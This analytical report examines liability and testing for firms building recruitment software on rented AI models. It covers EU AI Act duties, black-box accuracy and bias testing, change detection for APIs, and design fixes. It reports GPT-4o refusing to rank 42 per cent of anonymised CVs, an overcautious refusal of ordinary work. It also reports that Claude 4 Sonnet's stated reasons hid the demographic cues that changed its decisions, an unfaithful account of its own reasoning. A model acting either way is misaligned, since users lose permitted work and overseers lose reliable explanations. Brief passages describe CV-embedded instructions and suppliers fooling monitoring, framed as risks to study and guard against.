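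*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) applies the comparison with generic drugs differently, to firms that modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it. It suggests that such a firm might have to show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, much as a generic maker shows equivalence. That would catch faults the firm had introduced but not those it had inherited. Generic metoclopramide, for example, was equivalent to Reglan and carried the same risk of tardive dyskinesia.

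They also warn that firms with too little access to the underlying model, or too little information about it, may be unable to identify and reduce risks. On this point the comparison favours placing more of the duty on the developer, because the Court excused the generic maker even though it knew more about its product than the software firm does about its own.

### A product that can change after the sale

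In the EU and Britain, as Williams and colleagues describe, a drug company can make a small manufacturing change by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a major change that could affect the medicine's safety, quality or efficacy. A pharmacist can assume that this month's tablets are the same as last month's, but a software firm cannot assume this about a hosted model unless the developer has promised to keep the version fixed.

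The FDA faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. According to Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, it at first authorised only devices with "locked algorithms", whose code and outputs do not change with use. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks regulators should now put less weight on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. With drugs, for example, the FDA learns a good deal from trials, but new risks emerge once doctors prescribe the drug to a much larger and more varied population. She thinks a company that learns of a new risk should report it to the FDA, and that lawsuits should force the information out if it doesn't.

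I would add that the product has to stay the same long enough for the evidence to accumulate, a condition that Sharkey's drug example meets. Twenty years of reports about metoclopramide all concerned one molecule. If a developer replaces its model every year, last year's complaints about the CV ranker may describe a fault that no longer exists and not cover a new one.

Generics also reach the market only after doctors have had years of experience with the original, but firms can build on an AI model the day it comes out, when outsiders know least about it.

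This difference is a strong argument for requiring the developer to give notice of changes. The firm also has work to do, because a declared accuracy figure means little after an update unless somebody repeats the test.

### No agency holds the label

Every generic copies the brand-name label, so a stronger warning on that label reaches the whole market. When Mensing and Demahy fell ill, the FDA could not order a brand-name maker to change a label, though it could withdraw the drug's approval if the company refused. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes.

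No public body keeps an approved list of warnings for a language model. The nearest equivalent to the FDA is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level. A model that marks down applicants with career gaps would probably not meet that standard, even if many recruitment tools used it.

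The office can also demand information and obtain access to models for evaluation. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). None of these measures produces text that the software firm could copy into its instructions.

Supervision of AI is also divided, whereas the FDA regulated both Reglan and its generic copies. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI Office supervises both the model and the product when one company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions for sectors such as policing and finance. The CV ranker runs on another company's model, so a national authority will supervise the ranker while the AI Office supervises the model. A national inspector who finds the career-gap fault in the ranker has no power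 to make the model's developer correct it.

The software firm may complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act, but a biased model does not necessarily break any rule its developer must follow. Sotomayor's solution for generic makers worked in theory because the company could take its evidence to an agency with authority over every manufacturer's label. The software firm's evidence goes instead to the developer, which has reasons to downplay a fault.

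AI models have no official label, so a firm that deploys one cannot use the generic makers' best defence, that the law dictated the wording of their labels. The lack of a label also means that a fault in the model can reach hundreds of products with nobody obliged to announce it. This second consequence seems weightier to me, and it favours a duty on the developer to warn its customers directly.

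### Listed uses and open uses

A drug label lists the conditions the drug treats, and its maker has run trials for those conditions. Patients sometimes go beyond those limits, as Mensing and Demahy did when they took metoclopramide for years, but everyone could see from the label where the evidence stopped.

A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer may have tested it on law exams and computer code, and perhaps on questions about gender and occupation, but is unlikely to have tested how it ranks Dutch CVs for warehouse jobs. Williams and colleagues concede that developers are unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every modification that others make. The software firm, however, knows what its tool is for and can run something like a trial for that one purpose. This is the strongest argument for holding the deploying firm responsible.

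American law has a closer precedent than the drug cases. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the families of two Navy sailors sued companies that had made equipment such as pumps and turbines for ships. The equipment needed asbestos parts, but the companies delivered it without them, and others added them later. The Supreme Court held six to three that the equipment makers had a duty to warn. Sharkey points out that the majority and the dissent both argued from Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought the maker of the whole product was often better placed than the parts maker to warn of the danger from that product. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the maker of the dangerous part understood the danger best.

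If the ranker is the finished product and the model is a part, Kavanaugh's reasoning puts the duty to warn on the software firm. But under his majority opinion, the equipment maker had that duty only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the combined product was likely to be dangerous. That is easier to show for asbestos than for a bias in a model's billions of parameters.

### The facts that the drug cases cannot supply

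How far this should excuse the recruitment firm depends on what a company with only API access can do. If it can expose a penalty for career gaps by sending the model pairs of altered CVs, then it has chosen not to know about the penalty, and *Levine* is a better precedent for it than *Mensing*. If it can remove most of the penalty in its own software, its lack of access to the weights matters less than the argument from control implies. For faults it can neither detect nor remove, it has to rely on the developer to tell it, and whether that happens depends on what developers disclose and how much of it reaches a customer of its size.

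## What a firm can learn by testing a model from outside

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the recruitment-software firm to declare how accurate its ranker is, and the firm can measure this with only API access. It sends the model some CVs, compares the rankings with the answers it believes correct, and counts the mistakes. This is black-box testing, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. The main difficulty is that a reliable figure takes more CVs than a small firm might expect. Some faults would also go undetected in any test the firm could afford.

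### Measuring accuracy on the firm's own task

The firm starts with labelled cases, which are CVs with the right answer already recorded. A ranking has no single right answer, so the firm has to ask recruiters a question they can settle, such as whether the applicant deserves an interview for the job. Two experienced recruiters judge each CV without seeing the ranker's output, and a third decides when they disagree. The ranker is correct about a CV if it puts a suitable applicant above the employer's cut-off or an unsuitable one below it.

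The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, advise providers to choose a number, justify it in writing and store it with every test result. An inspector can then dispute the choice, which is harder when the number appears only in the code.

Suppose the ranker is correct on 180 of 200 CVs. Another 200 CVs would have given a slightly different count, so the firm should report a range with the 90 per cent figure. The usual choice is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which here runs from about 85 to 94 per cent. The method used to calculate it gives a range that contains the true figure 95 times in 100. A language model may also give different answers for the same CV on different calls, so the firm should send each CV several times and record how much its rank changes.

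Comparing two versions of the model takes many more cases. Suppose the old version is right 90 per cent of the time (p₁ = 0.90) and the new one 87 per cent (p₂ = 0.87). The number of labelled CVs needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to 7.85 × 0.2031 ÷ 0.0009, or roughly 1,770. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the firm an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop when it is real. At ten minutes a CV, one recruiter would need about 295 hours to label 1,770 of them, before anyone gave a second opinion. Bigger faults are much cheaper to find. Paul and Nandy give the example of an advisory chatbot whose rate of invented answers climbs from 4 to 9 per cent after its operator rebuilds the document index it searches. By the same formula, about 380 cases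 for each period would show that.

The firm needs fewer CVs if it runs both versions on the same ones. If the new version gets 5 per cent of them wrong that the old one got right, and 2 per cent right that the old one got wrong, about 610 CVs are enough to detect the difference. The old version may no longer be available when the firm wants to compare them, so the firm has to save that version's answers as it goes along.

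Average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. If disabled people make up 5 per cent of applicants, a random sample of 1,770 CVs contains about 90 of theirs, and an accuracy figure based on 90 CVs has a margin of about six points either way. To compare two versions for this group as reliably as for everyone, the firm needs 1,770 of the group's CVs, which means labelling about 35,400 CVs chosen at random. The error that hurts applicants most is placing a suitable person below the cut-off, and only suitable applicants' CVs can be used to measure it. If one applicant in five is suitable, the sample must be five times larger again. The firm could select disabled applicants' CVs deliberately, but it would need to know who is disabled, which is the kind of sensitive data that Article 4a lets it process only exceptionally. If the firm checks twenty groups, each with a 5 per cent chance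 of a false alarm, it should expect about one alarm even from a ranker that treats them all alike.

Matched pairs avoid most of this expense. The firm takes 200 real CVs, makes a copy of each with a two-year career gap, and ranks both. The firm needs no labels because the two CVs describe the same person and should rank about the same. If the effect of the gap varies between CVs with a standard deviation of ten places, 200 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average penalty of two places in a hundred, the limit the firm set in its risk file. An average penalty of eleven places would be unmistakable. Paul and Nandy use the same design for free text, changing only a demographic detail in a request and comparing eight measurable features of the answers.

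Paired CVs test only the features the firm thought to vary. A model may mark down women for the sports they list or the verbs they use, and a test that swaps first names would miss this. The labelled sample of real CVs would reveal such a pattern if it were large enough, so a careful firm needs both kinds of test.

### What hospitals found when they tested

American hospitals provide the best evidence that customers can catch a supplier's overstatement. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly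 chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results for Epic's first model in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The researchers could test the model without seeing inside it because they had its scores and their own patients' records, from which they could work out afterwards who had developed sepsis.

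Epic released a second version in 2022 that dealt with several of the criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The paper's source for Epic's figures was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. So outside tests exposed a weak product, and the supplier replaced it with a better one. But the replacement has spread slowly, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the original as of August 2025.

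A tool can score well on this measure and still be tiresome to use. When the new model was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among patients without it produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next twelve hours. The score also depends on what the tester counts. When Wong and colleagues judged every prediction during a stay instead of each patient once, the range fell to 0.72 to 0.83. The CV ranker's declared accuracy will depend on similar choices, so the firm has to state them beside the figure.

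The hospitals also differed in ways the supplier could not have put on a label. The risk score threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. The test left out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic does not regard the model's scores as reliable. Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test the model on its own patients. Every hospital in the study had first had the model adjusted to its own past records, so the study does not show how the unadjusted version performs.

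This supports the case for placing the accuracy duty on the deploying firm. Epic reported its figures for its second model honestly enough, but Michigan still could not tell from them which setting to use. A language model's developer knows even less about the CVs an employer will upload.

Many hospitals, however, don't test their models. A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested some of their models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local testing was more common at richer hospitals and at those that had built their own models rather than using their record vendor's. Yet a hospital that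 bought its model has more to learn from a test, because it knows less about the model.

More recent figures support this. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the federal health department, reported that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 per cent the year before. Most had evaluated some of their models, but fewer had evaluated most or all of them. In the survey behind these figures, each hospital reports what proportion of its predictive tools it has checked on its own data, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes. The survey doesn't measure the quality of those checks. Hospitals answered before May 2025, when the federal duty to look for discrimination in their tools began, so testing for bias may have become more common since.

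The tools are also getting harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that, among the 2,351 hospitals that answered the 2025 round of the same survey, more had generative AI than predictive AI. A hospital can eventually check a sepsis score against whether the patient developed sepsis, but a model that drafts a discharge summary can go wrong in many ways, and somebody has to read the summary to find the errors.

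### When the model behind the API changes

The firm's accuracy figure describes the model it tested, so the firm also has to know whether the same model is still answering.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the best-known test of whether an API is serving the same model as a reference. The reference is either a copy of the model that the tester runs or the same API at an earlier date. The tester collects answers of up to 50 tokens from both sources, using the same 25 or so prompts about ten times each. The test then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the sources are not running the same thing.

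In trials with known changes, the test caught the typical change 77 per cent of the time. It detected quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save computing power, though it was much weaker against the mildest form. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were snippets of Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, the three researchers applied the test, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) that offered Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights, and some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

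Resellers can be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. The models that one of them sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's own on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. Passing would not have proved a reseller honest, because the test covers only the prompts in it.

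A single check costs little, but running this test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this to 14 cents. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs will return the logarithms of the highest few. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities from one day with those from the next. These values vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server handles many customers' requests at once, but the averages are steady enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

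The researchers watched 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the companies. When they asked four of the companies about earlier changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. They detected no changes on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, and 34 of the 37 involved models with published weights, which many companies compete to host cheaply. A firm that rents a fixed version directly from its developer may therefore see fewer such changes than one that looks for the lowest price. The researchers could not tell a new model from a change of hardware, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, returned the probabilities.

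For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text. An API has a "temperature" setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but for a few prompts two tokens tie as the most likely and the answer varies between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always produces the same one. The researchers find tied prompts, record the usual mix of answers, and repeat the prompts regularly. Three identical answers to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model with an even tie gives the same token three times in a row in one case out of four. Five tied prompts all do so by chance only about once in a thousand times.

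Over 23 days they saw lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a notice in the public changelog of the host, Together AI, where customers could have read that it had redirected users of one Mistral model to another twice its size. The endpoints were again mostly cheap ones, so the rate of change is probably higher than customers of the large developers see.

An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but not whether the ranker has become worse. It makes sense to run it every hour, for a few dollars a year at most, and to repeat the accuracy test on 610 saved CVs when it goes off. A firm that tests this way can detect a change without waiting for whoever has to announce it.

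Intermittent faults are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which errors in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. The errors went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault cut the CV ranker's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent on the requests it affected, overall accuracy would fall by about three points, a difference that takes 1,770 labelled CVs to establish. A firm checking 50 rankings a week would see nothing unusual, even though roughly one applicant in six was being ranked much less accurately.

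Anthropic had another such episode in 2026. In March and April, users complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. A bug then made the tool discard its record of earlier reasoning on every turn after a long pause, instead of just once as planned. Finally, an instruction limited the text between steps to 25 words, which hurt the quality of the code. The model's weights had not changed. The API was also unaffected, so the CV ranker would have worked as before, but a product built with Anthropic's kit for making agents would have been affected.

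Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The 25-word rule had passed several weeks of internal testing before release, and the bug had passed code reviews and automated tests. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop from the 25-word rule. User reports had led the company to the faults.

The episode weakens the assumption that whoever controls the model will notice its faults. A customer with a single task can check it in more depth than a developer, who checks many tasks lightly. But Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, even with access to the code. A customer who saw only worse answers, and did not know the dates of the three changes, would have had little chance of finding the cause.

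### What testing from outside cannot settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries will find some failures but will search inefficiently for the rest and struggle to explain any of them. An auditor who also has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model hardest towards a mistake, look at what happens inside the model, and train it further to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts leave hidden. The paper also asks for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the developer's documents, data and internal test results.

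Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur replied later that year, in effect, that the right level of access depends on what the auditor is trying to prove. They recommended black-box access as the minimum for every audit, because it protects trade secrets and is easy to standardise, and more access where a particular claim requires it. The sepsis studies fit their view, because outputs were enough to test whether the model worked on a hospital's own patients. Casper's argument is stronger for faults that a random sample is unlikely to contain.

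Suppose a firm tests 300 two-page CVs to check whether the model sometimes ignores the second page, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the firm can rule out rates much above 1 per cent but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ n. A model that ranks 50,000 such CVs a year could pass this test and still ignore 500 second pages. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

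Even that guarantee does not hold against deliberate attacks, because an applicant who hides instructions in a CV does not pick them at random. He can try different wordings on a similar model until one works, then share it with friends. A tester who has the weights has an advantage here, because he can search for the weak spot systematically, while the software firm has to guess.

The firm can show by testing that the ranker penalises career gaps, but no number of queries will produce a list of the texts the model learned from. Even the sensitive tests for changes reveal only that somebody has altered the model, not what they trained it on.

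The firm also cannot easily tell whether its own test was fair. If the labelled CVs were online before the developer collected its training text, the model may have been trained on them, which would inflate its score. This problem is known as contamination. CVs that the firm gathered itself are safer, but every test sends them to the developer's server, and unless the contract forbids it, the developer could use them to train the next version. The firm would then be comparing a new version trained on the CVs with an old one that was not.

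A supplier could also cheat on the tests. Chauvin and colleagues point out that it could recognise monitoring requests and answer only those consistently, or store its old answers and replay them. They think the damage to its reputation if it were caught would outweigh the gain. A firm can make cheating harder by testing with ordinary CVs at ordinary times of day, so that the tests look like its normal traffic.

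Finally, outside testing can partly identify what causes a problem. An eleven-place penalty for a career gap might come from the rented model, a phrase in the firm's own instructions, or a parser that scrambles dates. The firm can find out which by changing one of these at a time and running the matched pairs again. If the penalty remains with new instructions and a new parser but disappears with another developer's model, the fault lies in the first model, and the firm can trace it no further. Punzi and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. Closed models are opaque because companies keep them secret, and models with published weights are opaque because nobody can easily follow what their billions of numbers do. Only disclosure by the developer could remove the first obstacle, and nothing yet fully removes the second. A firm that cannot retrain the model may still choose a sensible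 remedy without knowing which part of the training caused the penalty.

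## What a firm can fix without changing the model

Suppose the recruitment-software firm's tests show that a two-year career gap moves an applicant down eleven places in a ranking of 100. Article 9 of the AI Act prioritizes design changes over warnings to employers, and the firm can redesign every part of its software except the model.

### Asking the model for less

The firm can stop asking the model for the output that goes wrong. The model could extract jobs, dates and qualifications from each CV without scoring anyone, and fixed rules could turn those facts into a score. A recruiter could read the rules and change them.

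Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, give some reason to expect this to help. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented CVs, varying the names to suggest different races or genders. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording shifted slightly with the name, mostly in extreme cases. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could change the decision in either direction. Such changes tend to cancel out, so an audit that compares average results by group might miss them.

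The size and direction of a bias also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, keeping the work history the same but varying the signs of gender and ethnicity. Five models estimated salaries that were on average 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions, whichever of two recruiter roles the prompt assigned. The same models' job recommendations leaned only slightly more towards management for the male versions, although GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions overlapped only partly. Studies that ask newer models whom to interview usually find a preference for women. A firm that has tested one output for bias therefore knows little about bias in the next output it adds.

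### Instructions to be fair

Adding a sentence to the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with each CV, costs almost nothing. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that this approach appeals to users who cannot access the model's weights. In a narrow test, where Meta's Llama 3 8B had to identify whom a sentence referred to, one elaborate prompt cut a measure of bias from 27.8 to 5.7 per cent, but accuracy also fell from 94.9 to 90.3 per cent. A simpler instruction cut the bias only to 25.8 per cent.

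Hiring prompts contain more than a CV and an instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With nothing else in the prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

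The researchers then added the name, location and culture of a real employer, taken from its public careers page, and kept the anti-bias instructions. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and about 15 for the worst single combination. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, which is no defence for a firm that has to treat applicants equally.

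Further changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but they found gaps of similar size after deleting it from the prompt. The CV ranker normally runs under their "realistic" condition, because every employer uploads a vacancy that describes the company.

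*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Japan. Five models scored 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, with each CV submitted under twelve male and twelve female names for each of two jobs. The models scored women about 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling them to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only one wording, so a better one may exist, but the firm would have to retest it with each new employer's text.

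### Trusted documents

A firm can address errors of fact with retrieval. It searches documents it trusts for passages relevant to each question and sends them to the model with the question, so that the model can answer from them. Air Canada's chatbot could have used the airline's own page on bereavement fares this way.

Retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. Varun Magesh and other researchers at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval and reported in 2025 that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. In the CV ranker, retrieval could supply the employer's criteria or explain an unfamiliar foreign qualification. It would do little about the career-gap penalty, because the penalty does not come from a factual error.

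### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

An input filter removes the detail that triggers the fault. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program that replaced every name with a placeholder. Women's advantage almost disappeared, as expected, since the male and female versions of each CV were now identical. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 per cent of the CVs with placeholders, apparently because the placeholders set off its own safety filter. A label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid the refusals, and the firm could test this in an afternoon.

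For career gaps, the firm could replace "2016 to 2019" with "three years" before the CV reaches the model. The CV would still show the length of each job but not the gaps between jobs. It would also no longer show how recent the experience is, so a nurse who left the wards in 2009 would look the same as one who left last month. The firm could reduce that problem by adding only whether the applicant had worked in the field within, say, the last five years.

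Filtering out names and pronouns fails when the rest of the text carries the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college alumni network, and the models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions. Keita and colleagues separated the name, title and pronouns from gendered descriptions such as "understanding" and "technical". Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap. Deleting those details would have left the rest of the gap. The researchers took the descriptions from lists that a language model had generated, and chose wording that matched stereotypes, so descriptions could account for a smaller share of the gap in real CVs. A firm cannot delete every adjective an applicant chooses, and some are evidence of her ability.

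An output filter changes or blocks the model's answers. For example, if the model ranks applicants with a career gap eleven places too low on average, the firm could move each of them up eleven places. But if the penalty varies between CVs with a standard deviation of ten places, about a third of these applicants would still be ranked more than ten places too high or too low. A similar correction for sex or ethnicity would require the firm to know these characteristics for each applicant and treat people differently because of them, which equality law restricts.

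Some firms use a second model to check the first. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI checkers of clinical notes were bad at noticing what a note had left out. Five kinds of remedy, including repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt, each made the checker stricter or more lenient, but none made it reliable enough to use on a single note. A checker in the CV ranker might likewise notice an invented job but miss a lost second page. Ordinary software is better at catching a lost page, because it can send each page separately and count the answers.

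A filter that looks for prejudice in the model's stated reasons would probably find nothing. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned either.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A firm can use a confidence threshold to decide which CVs the model handles alone and which go to a recruiter. It might rank each CV five times and refer those whose position varies widely, or refer those near the cut-off. This catches random errors well but is much weaker against bias, because a model that marks down every career gap by the same amount will produce the same unfair result each time.

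*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a comparable choice about which cases to review in the American food benefit programme, where officials in each jurisdiction must keep payment errors below a target. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, would raise that to 27. For the CV ranker, the equivalent of ordinary review is a recruiter reading a random sample of low-ranked CVs in full.

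With 300 applicants, an average penalty of eleven places in a hundred pushes people down by 33 positions. A recruiter who reads the 33 CVs just below the cut-off will therefore find many of the applicants who would have been above it without the penalty.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Referring a case to a recruiter helps only if the recruiter disagrees with a wrong ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates. When the researchers simulated an AI that favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations first made people 13 per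 cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, but expertise may not help as much as employers hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

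In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of correct ratings. They were better at spotting undeserved praise than undeserved criticism. If five rankings in a hundred were wrong, reviewers with this record would catch about two and question nine or ten that were right. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so noticing a disagreement often had no effect.

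The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a program recommends 100 candidates for each job and recruiters may use or ignore the list. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity.

| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
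|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the program's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching by themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the last row may differ from the others. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, and one of the two researchers works for Jobindex. Still, human review improved the program's selections here, while people in Wilson's experiment mostly copied the simulated AI.

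The working conditions probably explain much of the difference. Jobindex hides names and photographs, and its recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and could search for people the program had left out. An employer that reads only the ranker's first fifty CVs will never see a strong candidate who ranked 140th, though it can still reject a weak one who ranked too high. The software firm can influence these conditions through design, for instance by showing the recruiter a few unranked CVs before revealing any scores.

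### Keeping the same version, or training a new one

Developers commonly sell dated versions of their models, and a firm that specifies one in its API calls won't be moved automatically to the next. Staying on one version keeps past tests useful. It also keeps the fault, but the firm has measured it and built its filters around it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how much hiring bias can change between model versions. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) offered phone interviews to applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap. A filter that corrected for GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have made GPT-4o-mini's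 worse.

A fixed version lasts only until the developer retires it. By that date, which the firm does not choose, it has to repeat its tests, rewrite its prompt and, if the change is substantial, assess conformity again. This work is manageable if the firm has kept its 610 labelled CVs. If it had to label a new set of that size, two recruiters who each spent ten minutes on every CV would need about 200 hours between them.

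Fine-tuning through the developer's service changes the model's weights, which a prompt does not, though the firm controls only the examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) explains that the customer pays for the training and then for each use of the altered model. To reduce the career-gap penalty, the firm could upload pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap, with the same correct score for both. Uploading its customers' past hiring decisions would be a mistake, since the model would learn the recruiters' prejudices along with their judgement.

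*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) compares prompting with fine-tuning on models that choose between options containing misleading cues. A warning in the prompt improved GPT-4o's robustness by 3.5 to 12 per cent. Fine-tuning on purpose-made examples produced much larger gains, and sometimes made a model more accurate with the cues than the original was without them. Neither method is safe to use without wider testing, because correcting one bias can worsen another, as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns. Fine-tuning also ties the firm to its supplier, because the firm cannot take the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

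### Moving to another supplier

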